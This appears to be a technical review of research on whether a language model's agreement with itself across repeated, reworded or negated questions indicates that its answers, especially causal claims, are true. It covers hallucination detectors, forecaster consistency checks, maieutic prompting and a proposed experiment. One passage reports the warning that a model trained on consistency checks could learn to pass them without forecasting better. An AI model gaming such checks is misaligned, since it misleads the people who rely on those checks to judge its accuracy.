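Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and compared each first answer with three more answers to the same question. All three extra answers repeated the first answer's error in four of nine cases for one model and two of eight for the other. Agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.79, whereas asking for a confidence figure along with the answer gave 0.96 and 0.94. These numbers are rough because there were so few errors, but asking a model how sure it is is worth trying before checking it with many questions.

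Most of these studies repeat the same question, which is a weaker test than changing its polarity. A model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times might still answer correctly when the question is negated. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because negation was one of several changes in its 23,170 observations. In 5.24% of all observations, the answers were highly consistent and wrong, so the error rate among consistent answers must be higher. In 77.7% of these cases, the model gave an identical wrong answer to all three variants, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

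A model may also give the same answer to a negated question in that study because it has overlooked the "not", and a filter that checks only for agreement can't distinguish this from a learned error.

### Estimating the ratio

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) provides the numbers needed to estimate *r* and *q* for a real model. Joo, Min and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, roughly a thousand questions from each of two collections. They then asked the questions again, but started the model's answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be".

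Between 83% and 90% of the correct answers survived the change, compared with 33% to 48% of the wrong ones. The ratio *r*/*q* ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 depending on the phrase and the collection, close to the 2.25 in the worked example. In the HotpotQA collection, 34.5% of the original answers were correct. By the odds formula, 50% to 57% of the answers that survived the change were correct.

That is a real gain, but it leaves the analyst with an answer about as likely to be wrong as right. The phrases also change only the tone of the original question, so this ratio may not carry over to a question that reverses the claim.

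One ratio for a whole set of questions can also mislead, because difficulty confounds it. Easy questions get answers that are both consistent and correct, which alone creates a correlation between the two. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests this on models that carry out tasks in several steps. On easy tasks, three of the four models were 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate when they behaved consistently. On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in an answer scored as wrong.

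The study defines hard tasks by the models' low average accuracy on them, so many of the consistent answers there were bound to be wrong. But the edges an analyst needs to check are also difficult, unlike the well-established one from smoking to lung cancer. A correlation between consistency and accuracy measured mostly on easy questions is little evidence that consistent answers about difficult edges are true.

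### What the detectors detect

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how much stable and unstable errors contribute to results on well-known hallucination tests. They ran 16 open models on multiple-choice questions while changing details that shouldn't matter. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples at the start of the prompt 50 times.

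When the answer options in Med-HALT were reordered, each model changed its answer to between 31% and 70% of the questions, and 10 of the 16 models did so on more than half. Overall accuracy barely reflected these changes. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% in every order, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, yet changed its answer to 61% of the questions. Many of the changes involved numbers. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered that it takes 1, 2, 3 or 4 lobes to form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the options.

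These percentages are sensitive to the method, since a question counts as changed if the answer differs in just one of 20 orders. Shuffling the options is also different from asking a question in opposed wordings. A model that favours whichever option comes first will look very inconsistent when the options are shuffled, but may answer a question and its negation without conflict.

On TruthfulQA the errors were mostly stable. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave wrong answers 61% of the time but changed its answer to only 17% of the questions. The model must therefore have answered at least 43% of the questions wrongly in every version. For example, it consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but far fewer texts mention her.

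TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, so a high share of stable errors is no surprise. The analyst needs to know whether causal questions are more like those in TruthfulQA or those in Med-HALT. Many popular misconceptions are causal claims, such as that cold weather gives people colds. The link between bad food and violent crime is plausible and fits a familiar story about poor neighbourhoods, so an error about it is probably stable. A question about an obscure pair of county statistics might be more like the one about the tooth.

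Ganesh and colleagues then tested four simple hallucination detectors. Three use the model's probabilities or its internal representation of the answer, and one asks the model whether its answer is correct. For each model, they averaged each detector's scores separately for correct and incorrect answers, and for stable and unstable ones. They used a statistical test across the 16 models to check whether each difference was reliable.

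| | Reliable difference between correct and incorrect answers | Reliable difference between stable and unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 detectors | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuations of Wikipedia passages) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness. This is somewhat too strong, since half of the tests for correctness found a difference. The p-values also measure how regularly a difference appears across models, not how large it is. But the techniques found no reliable difference (one with a p-value below 0.05) on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, as one would expect if they respond to correctness only where it coincides with consistency.

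Consistency can fall because a model has become more accurate. In one Wiki-FACTOR passage, about a bar owner called Tarracino, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually chose a continuation that put his retirement in 1992. When Ganesh and colleagues gave it retrieved documents, only some paraphrases of the passage retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model switched to the correct year only when it had that document. The probability that two paraphrases would get the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so an analyst who looked only at agreement would have preferred the model without retrieval, which was usually wrong.

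### Making probabilities add up

One could also use conflicts between a model's answers to compute better answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* with predictions, for which the truth may not be known for years. A forecaster's probabilities for P and not-P should sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives 0.8 to P and 0.4 to not-P. If these were the prices at which a bookmaker traded tickets worth $1, a trader could sell one ticket of each kind to the bookmaker for $1.20 and would later owe exactly $1, because either P or not-P must come true. Making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage. A bookmaker who never changed the prices would lose without limit, so Paleka and colleagues imagine one who adjusts them after each trade by a standard logarithmic rule. The size of the violation is the largest profit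 that a trader can then guarantee. With *p* as the forecast for P and *n* as the forecast for not-P, it is

violation = −2 log [ √(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*) ]

Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 have a violation of about 0.05. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 roughly meet that threshold. The measure is stricter when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their violation is almost six times as large.

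The trader's best strategy also gives a merged forecast for P:

merged forecast = √(*p*(1 − *n*)) / [ √(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*) ]

For forecasts of 0.8 for P and 0.4 for not-P, the formula gives P a probability of 0.71. The first forecast means odds of 4 to 1 for P. The second implies a probability of 0.6 for P, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The geometric mean of 4 and 1.5 is 2.45, and odds of 2.45 to 1 are a probability of 0.71. The formula weights both answers equally because nothing in them shows which is better.

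Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with questions about events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly violations of some of their ten checks correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

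| Check | What must hold | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P have equal probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P times "Q, given P" equals "both P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

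Overall, consistency correlated with accuracy. But the negation check, the one most similar to asking a causal question in opposed polarities, gave contradictory results. On the news questions, forecasters that violated it less were, if anything, less accurate. A second measure of violation gave similar results, with 0.67 for the market questions and −0.13 for the news questions.

The 0.60 correlation is only slightly higher than the 0.55 correlation between the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam and their Brier scores on the same questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the 0.60 correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

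A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, since 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 times 0.5 isn't 0.5. It fails only three of the ten checks, and on the news questions those three had the highest correlations with accuracy by the arbitrage measure. A check seems to be informative when passing it requires some knowledge. Similarly, a model that denied every causal relation would pass most of the causal checks.

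These correlations compare one forecaster with another, but the analyst has one model and wants to know which of its answers to trust. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examines this difference with medical questions. Across models, consistency was linked to vulnerability to known mistakes, but within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict where mistakes were more likely. If the same is true of causal questions, consistency could help the analyst choose a model but not decide which of its edges to trust.

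Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. They asked GPT-4o mini each question and its negation, then merged the two answers into a new forecast with the formula above. On the news questions, the average violation of the negation check fell from 0.036 to 0.012, but the Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.204. This erased almost a third of the model's advantage over always answering 50%. Repeating the procedure on its own results reduced the violation to 0.004 but left the Brier score at 0.201. Violations of the conditional check more than doubled.

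They don't explain the loss. Perhaps the model handled negated questions less well, so merging brought in errors from those answers. Merging each answer with the answer to a paraphrase did slightly better than leaving it alone (a Brier score of 0.176), as one would expect if averaging removes some random variation. But they saw no reliable improvement across their experiments, and making two answers agree adds no information about the world.

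They also warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. Researchers still propose this kind of training. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency, but it also notes that checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy requires an external source of truth, because the model can't work out by itself which of its answers were correct.

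### A method that did correct answers

An earlier method, *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), used statements and their negations to correct a model's answers, and improved accuracy a lot. It is named after Socrates' practice of questioning people until their contradictions came out. The researchers had noticed that GPT-3 often gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation. For example, it accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

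The method works on statements that are either true or false, in four steps.

1. The model explains why the statement would be true, and separately why it would be false. For "War cannot have a tie", an explanation on the true side was that a war always has a victor and a loser.
2. The model judges each explanation and its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, Jung and colleagues call the explanation "logically integral". If not, the model explains the explanation in the same two ways, and the procedure drops any branch that still ends in a statement that fails the test.
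3. Each surviving explanation gets a weight, and a small separate model judges which statements imply or contradict each other.
4. A program called a MAX-SAT solver finds the combination of true and false verdicts that satisfies the greatest total weight of these constraints. The verdict on the original statement is the answer.

The weight of an explanation E compares the probability of the answer "true" for E with the probability of the same answer for its negation:

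weight = [Pr(true | E) − Pr(true | not E)] / [Pr(true | E) + Pr(true | not E)]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for E and 0.3 for not-E, the weight is 0.5. If it gives 0.9 for both, the weight is 0. An explanation that the model accepts only because it accepts everything therefore has no influence on the result.

GPT-3's accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of common-sense statements, rose from 58.1% with ordinary prompting to 72.5%. On CREAK, a set of claims about people and things, it rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. A majority vote over many sampled explanations reached only 61.4% on Com2Sense and 70.5% on CREAK, so the gain didn't come just from asking more often.

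It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the negation test, because Jung and colleagues never removed that test alone. Removing the separate model that judges which statements contradict each other lowered accuracy on Com2Sense to 65.6%. Having the model explain only the original statement, and not the resulting explanations, lowered it to 61.3%. The method also started from a model that was barely better than guessing and often ignored negation, so there were many unstable errors to remove.

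False statements could still survive. When experts reviewed 50 questions that the method had answered wrongly, they found only 42% of the explanations it had accepted to be perfectly factual. (Some of the "wrong" answers were defensible, since the questions had no clear-cut answer.)

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes two related systems from other researchers. BeliefBank (2021) stores a model's answers and uses hand-written logical rules to flip those that clash with the others. ConCoRD (2022) has the model produce several candidate answers to each question, uses a second model to judge which answers conflict, and then selects a compatible set. The survey also cites a later model, Llama 2 70B (2023), that still contradicted itself, answering yes both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

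Unlike methods that only merge two numbers, these systems add information that the first model's answers didn't contain, either a rule written by a person or a second model's judgment of what contradicts what. That may be why maieutic prompting improved accuracy and merging the forecasts didn't, though the models and questions differed so much that the comparison is weak evidence.

### The case for catching unstable errors

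A defender of the Stony Brook method can accept that agreement doesn't establish truth and still argue that the check is worth having. Unstable errors make up a meaningful share of all errors, and the check catches them even if it misses the rest.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a main category of error. Their method, semantic entropy, beat a trained detector that could in principle recognize stable errors as well, which suggests that unstable errors were common. This evidence is indirect, since the trained detector may have been poor, but direct counts support the same conclusion. More than half of text-davinci-003's wrong answers changed when Joo and colleagues altered the opening phrase, and 11 of the 17 errors that Meyer and colleagues found lacked unanimous support.

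Of the 55 relations that the model affirmed, 28 are false. If half of the false ones come from stable errors, which the second answer always repeats, and the other half behave as if the errors were independent, the second answer flags about 11 relations, of which 8 are false. An analyst with time to investigate 11 relations would do better with these than with 11 picked at random, which would include only 5 or 6 false ones. Among the relations that pass, 55% are real, compared with 49% of the original 55.

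The check is a sensible way to decide which claims to examine first, but the claims it doesn't flag still need examining. It will probably become less useful as models improve, if Tan and colleagues are right that the unstable errors disappear first.

Their results also suggest that a second model is a better source of independent answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Part of that gap must exist because the larger model makes fewer factual errors overall. Still, a second model's answer to the plain question may be more useful to the analyst than the first model's answer to a negated one. A second model is least likely to help with a popular misconception, which will have appeared in both models' training text. The claim that bad food causes violent crime could well be one.

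## What the causal experiments measured

Most research on whether agreement indicates truth uses trivia, medical questions or forecasts. The Stony Brook group also ran three experiments on causal questions, but none compared asking ten questions with asking one, and only two counted wrong answers. Other researchers have scored models' causal claims against known answers but did not ask the ten questions.

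### GPT-4's ratings

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues put 110 queries to GPT-4 and reported that it produced the correct direction 103 times, or 94%. Of these queries, 42 proposed the inverse of the correct relationship and 68 proposed the correct one. The inverse claims got ratings from 1 to 3, with a median of 1, and the correct claims got ratings from 1 to 4, with a median of 2. So at least half of the claims that Zhang and colleagues considered correct got a rating that they treat as weak.

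The median for "correct" claims is probably low because roughly half of them named the effect as the cause, and GPT-4 would have been right to rate those low. At ten questions per edge, 110 queries would cover eleven edges. If a "correct" claim needed both the right cause and the right sign, each edge would supply three (questions 1, 3 and 4 in the health example), or 33 in all. If it needed only the right sign, with either variable as the cause, each edge would supply six, counting both general questions, or 66 in all. The actual number, 68, is close to the second count. The paper's one example of an inverse claim, that better grades cause more violent crime, also fits the second reading, since it has the wrong sign. If that reading is right, the two medians compare right signs with wrong signs, so they don't show whether GPT-4 rates real causal relations above nonexistent ones.

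The 94% is also hard to interpret. An edge has a direction, but a single rating of a single claim doesn't, so Zhang and colleagues must have somehow judged whether each rating fitted the right answer. They don't explain how, or where the right answers came from.

They also give no figure for the plain question alone, although they had the data. The answers to the two general questions about an edge already favor one variable or neither. Comparing that result with the full chart would have shown whether the other eight questions ever corrected a wrong verdict. Kitson and Constantinou's models did about as well on direction without the template, so the extra questions may contribute nothing to a high score.

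Zhang and colleagues also report that revising a causal graph with GPT-4's help improved its fit to the data by 70.69%. They measured fit with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances how well a graph matches the data against its complexity. The score went from −3673.4 to −6270.3. This is an improvement if lower is better, as in one common version of the BIC, but they state in their captions that higher is better. The percentage means little under either convention, because recording a variable in different units would shift both scores and change the percentage. The BIC also usually gives the same score to graphs that imply the same independencies, so a better score is no evidence that GPT-4 chose the right direction for the edges that PC leaves undirected.

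### Conflict in half the charts

Sng and colleagues ran PC on a county table with nine variables and got 18 edges. Six models answered the ten questions about each edge, which produced 108 charts, and the three-step reading rule gave each chart a verdict. Counting the verdicts in their results gives these totals:

| Model | Causality | No causality | Conflict ("hallucination") | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
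| GPT-4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 6 | 5 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 2 | 9 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7 | 10 | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 4 | 2 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 72.2% |
| All six | 29 | 25 | 54 | 50.0% |

Sng and colleagues conclude that the models hallucinated half the time, but they use "hallucinated" to mean a conflict under the reading rule. Nobody checked the other 54 verdicts against the facts, so the share of false causal claims could be well above or well below 50%.

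On seven of the 18 edges, one model's chart gave a consistent verdict of causality and another's gave a consistent verdict of no causality. These verdicts can't both be right, so at least seven of the 54 consistent verdicts (13%) are wrong. Some of these errors may come from the rule, which turns two ratings of 4 into "no causality". The true number of wrong verdicts is probably higher, since several models can make the same mistake, and a verdict of causality in this table doesn't specify which variable is the cause.

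GPT-4 and Gemini did better by this measure. Both had consistent charts for ten edges, and their verdicts matched on nine of them. This is mildly encouraging, though the two models were presumably trained on much the same text.

The list of edges also happens to test repeatability, because it includes two pairs of variables twice. It has edges in both directions between variables 1 and 7, which call for the same ten questions because the template covers both directions. It also lists the edge from variable 6 to variable 1 twice. Across six models, this gives twelve pairs of verdicts that should match, but only six do. In five of the six mismatched pairs, one chart had a conflict and the other didn't. The second listing of the edge from 6 to 1 may be a misprint, but even without it, two of six models changed their verdict when they rated the same pair of variables again.

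Small samples add to the uncertainty. Each model's rate comes from 18 charts, and a rate of 5 conflicts in 18 has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 53%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is probably real, but the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance.

### Retrieval and debate

Sng and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. In practice the text might come from research on county health, but for this experiment they wrote it themselves. For each edge in the graph, they supplied a sentence that stated the causal relation, such as "primary care physicians rate strongly affects life expectancy". The number of charts with a conflict fell from 54 to 12 out of 108. (They give the average rate after retrieval as 13.9%, but the six rates in their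 table average 11.1%.)

They describe the text as a mock version of the true causal graph, meant to show what retrieval could do with good data. But false sentences might have worked just as well. A model given the claim that the food supply strongly affects violent crime will presumably rate it consistently too. The experiment therefore shows that models mostly stick to a relation once the prompt supplies it.

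The 12 remaining conflicts, five of them from Llama 3 8B, are more surprising. One reason may be that "strongly affects" leaves most of the ten ratings open. It doesn't specify whether more doctors lengthen or shorten lives, or whether longer lives attract doctors. Real documents would leave even more open and might make answers less consistent, as the passage about Tarracino's retirement did in the study by Ganesh and colleagues.

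The second remedy was a debate in which two models answered each question and a third, the arbiter, read both answers and gave the final rating. To guarantee a disagreement, Sng and colleagues gave one debater a text stating that A strongly affects B and that B does not affect A, and gave the other a text stating the reverse. They tried four line-ups, with Gemini or GPT-4 as arbiter, and 9 of the 72 resulting charts (12.5%) had a conflict. They describe this as better than the 13.9% after retrieval. The corrected average for retrieval is 11.1%, which is lower than the debate's rate, but the gap is too small to show which remedy works better.

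The fair baseline for the debates is the 27.8% conflict rate that each arbiter had on its own, not the 50% average for all six models. The fall from 27.8% to 12.5% is still sizeable, but an arbiter could achieve it just by favoring one debater. If it always believed the first debater, its ratings would be perfectly consistent and it would confirm every edge that PC had drawn, including the false ones. The reported results do not rule this out, because Sng and colleagues give only the conflict rates, not the verdicts or whether they were correct. They suggest running the debates on a dataset with a known causal graph, which would settle the question.

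### Six students and nine edges

The user study in *CausalChat* counted wrong decisions. Zhang and colleagues recruited six university students with no expertise in epidemiology and gave each a graph of five county variables with nine undirected edges. For each edge, a student could choose a direction, remove the edge, or add a confounder or mediator. The students worked through three stages in a fixed order, choosing three edges to resolve in each.

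| Stage | Help available | Wrong decisions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIC score | 5 of 18 | 2.5 |
| 2 | BIC score and GPT-4's written answers | 7 of 18 | 3.3 |
| 3 | The same, plus charts and short justifications | 1 of 18 | 4.2 |

The students also worked faster with the charts, averaging 0.9 minutes per edge, compared with 3.3 minutes when they had to read GPT-4's full answers.

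Students made only one wrong decision in 18 with the charts, but the design makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the charts. By stage 3, every student had practiced on six edges and had spent stage 2 reading GPT-4's output about the same five variables. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that the students probably took the easy edges first, so the last three should have been the hardest. In that case, the table would understate the benefit of the charts. But the effect of the charts still can't be separated from the effects of practice and edge difficulty, which would bias the result in opposite directions. Assigning the edges at random and varying the order of the stages would have solved both problems.

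The error counts are also small. An exact test of 7 errors against 1 gives a p-value of about 0.04, and a test of 5 against 1 gives about 0.18. Both tests treat the 18 decisions in a stage as independent, but they come from only six people working on the same nine edges.

The more serious limitation for the question of polarity is that stages 2 and 3 both varied it. In stage 2 the students had ready-made prompts similar to those behind the charts, including ones about higher and lower levels of each variable. The study therefore compares two ways of displaying the answers to many questions, and no stage gave the students GPT-4's answer to a single plain question. If we take the results at face value, the students did slightly worse when they read those answers as text than when they had no language model, and the charts removed that disadvantage.

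The confidence scores are relevant to the original hypothesis that asking from several angles can raise confidence in a relation. Between stages 1 and 2, the students' confidence rose from 2.5 to 3.3 while their errors rose from 5 to 7. They may have taken on harder edges in stage 2, but then their confidence should have fallen. This suggests that confidence can grow without accuracy. With six students it is only a hint, but it is the only direct evidence from the Stony Brook studies on how the answers affect a person's confidence. One of the three experts who tried the tool asked for a disclaimer that some edges may be wrong or missing.

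### Scoring answers against known relations

Some researchers have counted false causal claims directly. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, work with pairs of events in news sentences, for which human annotators have recorded whether one event caused the other. They define a Causal Hallucination Rate:

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

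A positive value means the model tends to claim causes where there are none, and a negative value means it tends to miss real ones. The CHR equals (1 − *k*)(2*b* − 1), where *k* is knowledge and *b* is bias towards yes, as earlier. It therefore measures a model's lean towards yes, not the share of its claims that are false, and answering by coin toss gives a CHR of zero.

Zhao and Yan reduced the CHR by training. A large model first wrote two examples of careful reasoning, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair. Llama 3.1 8B imitated them on thousands of other pairs, and Zhao and Yan kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. The small model that they wanted to improve then rewrote each piece of reasoning in its own words before training on it. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with *k* and *b* worked out from its two accuracies, were:

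| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on causal pairs | 94.7% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy on non-causal pairs | 11.2% | 62.9% |
| CHR (percentage points) | 83.5 | 6.3 |
| *k* | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| *b* | 0.94 | 0.55 |

After training, the model's bias towards yes almost disappeared and its knowledge increased. But it now misses nearly a third of the real causes, and it still asserts a cause for 37% of the pairs that have none. Since only about 18% of the test pairs were causal, roughly 29% of its yeses were correct, compared with 19% before training. On a second collection, where just 4% of pairs were causal, the trained model had a low CHR of 11.4, but by the same arithmetic only about 7% of its yeses were correct, so a model with a low CHR can still make many false causal claims.

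Zhao and Yan also tried other researchers' methods on the same small model. A debate between agents with assigned roles barely changed the CHR, which ended at 82.5, although average accuracy on the two kinds of pair rose from 53.0% to 59.1%. (These figures can't both be exact, because together they imply an accuracy above 100% on causal pairs.) Sng and colleagues used much stronger models for their debate, so this result doesn't refute theirs. It does show that the two uses of "hallucination" can differ greatly, since a debate could remove most of the conflicts in a set of charts without changing the number of invented causes.

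In another test, Zhao and Yan added a false hint to every prompt, telling the model that causal pairs were unrelated and that unrelated pairs were causal. The trained model's average accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 63.1%. Sng and colleagues could have used a similar control in their retrieval experiment by planting false relations and counting how many the models accepted.

News events differ from county variables, and the analyst probably can't retrain a commercial model. The edges that Kumar and colleagues studied are closer to the analyst's task. They compared four ways of judging how far to trust an answer, using six graphs and about 2.5 million queries. The table gives the AUROC of each, where guessing scores 0.5.

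| Source of confidence | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across five prompts | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Agreement across several models | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Probability the model assigns to its yes or no | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Stated confidence did worse than guessing, so these models tended to express more confidence when they were wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence was a better signal than agreement for trivia, but agreement seems to be better for causal edges.

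Kumar and colleagues caution that none of these differences was statistically significant, with a smallest adjusted p-value of 0.1875. But their test could not have produced a lower one. With six graphs, the smallest possible p-value for a single comparison is 0.03125, when one method does better on every graph, and correcting for six comparisons multiplies that by six. So at least one difference held on all six graphs, and the lack of significance is little reason to doubt it.

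A better reason for caution is that most pairs in a sparse graph have no edge, so a method can get a good AUROC largely by recognizing pairs that clearly have none. The analyst cares more about the pairs that do have an edge. The F1 score measures this by combining the share of drawn edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. Kumar and colleagues' filter for agreement across prompts barely changed it (0.314 before and 0.310 after), because the filter removed true edges along with false ones.

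They also tested whether the false edges came from asking about each direction separately, by having four models choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct edge" in a single question. Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the true edges, up from 8%, but it added so many false edges that its graphs became less accurate overall. On the largest graph, it added an edge to 91% of the pairs that had none. Only one of the four models improved on both F1 and overall graph accuracy, and only slightly.

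### Studies that come closer

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a more favorable result for forced choices. On a set of difficult causal items, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when it had to answer yes or no to "Did c cause e?" and 0.988 when it had to choose between an arrow from c to e and an arrow from e to c. Models with up to 72 billion parameters also scored higher on the forced choice. Asking repeatedly and reasoning step by step only partly fixed the yes-or-no failure. These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues, because one of the two arrows was always correct here, whereas the models that Kumar and colleagues tested also had to recognize when no arrow belonged. Forced choice seems to work well for eliciting the direction of an effect but poorly for finding out whether there is one. The result also means that two yes-or-no answers may conflict because of the answer format,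 when the model has the right direction available.

*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version of the polarity check inside a larger system. Three algorithms analyze the data, and the system accepts whatever they all agree on. When they disagree about an edge, the system asks a language model for its direction twice, once with A presented as the cause and once with B. If the two answers name the same direction, the system counts them as a vote. If they conflict, it ignores the model and relies on the algorithms.

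The system also estimates how far to trust the model, by testing it on 30 pairs that the algorithms have already settled. The model's weight in a dispute is

weight = (*m* − 0.5)³ / [(*m* − 0.5)³ + (*a* − 0.5)³]

where *m* is the model's accuracy and *a* is the algorithms' accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time and the algorithms 80%, the model gets a weight of 0.70. The analyst could borrow this idea, since it gives a rough measure of a model's accuracy on the very variables in question without any outside labels.

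On a benchmark with 76 variables, the finished graph differed from the true one by 28 edits, compared with 69 for the next-best system that used a language model. But the three algorithms had already agreed on 96.6% of the pairs, and they were right about 99.6% of those. That left about 97 pairs in dispute. The double question was only one of several steps that dealt with them, so the overall score doesn't measure its contribution separately. The double question also applies only to the direction of an edge. The system doesn't reverse the question of whether an edge exists, which is where language models make most of their false claims.

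Allein and colleagues compared a check of this kind with human judgment. A causal chain about climate change passed their check if a model said yes to every link and no to every reversed link. They selected 18 chains that the models had tended to pass and 18 that they had tended to fail. Ten students judged the chains, four per chain. The majority accepted 27 of the 36 chains and disagreed with the models on half, so people accepted the two groups at about the same rate, roughly three in four.

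Passing the check had no apparent connection with whether the students found a chain convincing, but this evidence is weak because the students hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The check also rejects any chain that contains a real feedback loop, as some climate processes do.

### The missing experiment

Kumar and colleagues had known answers but didn't vary the polarity of their questions, while Allein and colleagues varied it without known answers. Peng and colleagues did both, but inside a system with too many other parts. An experiment that varied the polarity of questions with known answers, without those other parts, would be fairly simple.

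A test of this approach would start with a large set of causal relations whose truth and sign are known. The false ones should include pairs with a common cause as well as pairs with no connection, because the models in Kumar and colleagues' study often misidentified other kinds of causal connection as direct. Published graphs are a convenient source, but Kumar and colleagues found signs that five of their models had already learned one of the six graphs. Llama 3.3 70B could reproduce that graph almost perfectly from a description of its subject. Randomized trials published after the models' training ended would be safer, particularly large trials that found no effect. Wang and colleagues' matched questions, which cover common causes, chains, and pairs of causes with a shared effect, are another option.

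Each relation would then go through five procedures, each using ten calls to the same model with the same limit on reasoning.

| Procedure | The ten calls | What a comparison with it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Does changing A change B?" ten times | Whether other procedures do more than average out random variation |
| Paraphrase | Ten wordings of that question, all with the same polarity | Whether opposed questions do more than varied wording |
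| Template | The ten Stony Brook questions | Whether the published method works |
| Template with denials | Five questions about the effect of A on B, and five where yes means no effect | Whether denials expose a bias towards yes |
| Forced choice | "A affects B, B affects A, both, or neither", with the order of the options varied | Whether a better answer format makes the other questions unnecessary |

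The first call of the repetition procedure also serves as the single-question baseline, so the baseline needs no extra calls. Plain repetition is the most important control, because ten questions in every polarity could easily outperform one question for a reason unrelated to polarity.

To test detection, the researchers would record which of the model's initial yes answers each procedure flags, then compare the share of false claims caught when every procedure flags the same share of true ones. To test correction, they would count the false relations remaining in the final verdicts when every procedure accepts the same share of real ones. Holding that share equal matters because any procedure that answers "no" more often will reduce false claims, and Zhao and Yan's training shows how many real causes a model can reject as a result. The researchers should also fix the rule for reading the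 answers on one set of relations before testing it on another, so that they can't look at the results and then choose whichever definition of a conflict worked best.

The sample would have to be much larger than 18 edges. Suppose that repetition catches 30% of a model's false claims and the template catches 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 360 false claims per procedure (somewhat fewer if the analysis takes into account that all the procedures are tested on the same relations). If the model affirms 40% of the nonexistent relations it is asked about, the set needs about 900 nonexistent relations. With 400 real relations added, the five procedures would take 65,000 calls per model, a small fraction of what Kumar and colleagues ran. The models should include current frontier systems, since all six that Sng and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the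 largest that Kumar and colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters.

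## Conflicts among several causal claims

Suppose a model answers that poor health lowers people's income, that low income worsens a county's food supply, and that a bad food supply causes poor health. Each claim can pass the ten-question check, because the check covers one pair of variables at a time. Together the claims form a loop. It might be a real vicious circle that takes years to complete, but an analyst who wants a causal graph without cycles has to drop at least one of the claims.

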